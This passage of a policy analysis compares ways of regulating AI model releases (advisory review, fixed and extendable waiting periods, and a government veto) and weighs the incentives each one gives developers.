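Advice works best when the developer wants to know about a flaw and can fix it easily. An advisory reviewer needs no legislation and has little power to abuse, and engineers may speak more openly to someone who cannot punish them. A fixed waiting period gives more time for testing and for outsiders to strengthen their defences. It also treats every company alike, which makes favouritism difficult.

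An extendable wait is better at changing designs, but officials need good technical staff to explain what is wrong and a firm limit on how often they can extend the wait. If Congress authorised the extension, developers would no longer have to guess what threat lay behind a request, and much of the complaint about informal coercion would no longer apply.

A veto is the only one of the four that can keep a dangerous model off the market when its developer is willing to wait. This matters most for irreversible harm, such as the publication of a dangerous model's weights. But a mistaken refusal deprives the public of the model's benefits, so officials may hesitate to use the veto. If the developer puts the chance of refusal at 5%, the veto gives it reason to spend only $50 million on safer design, less than an extendable wait would if it expected officials to use that power.
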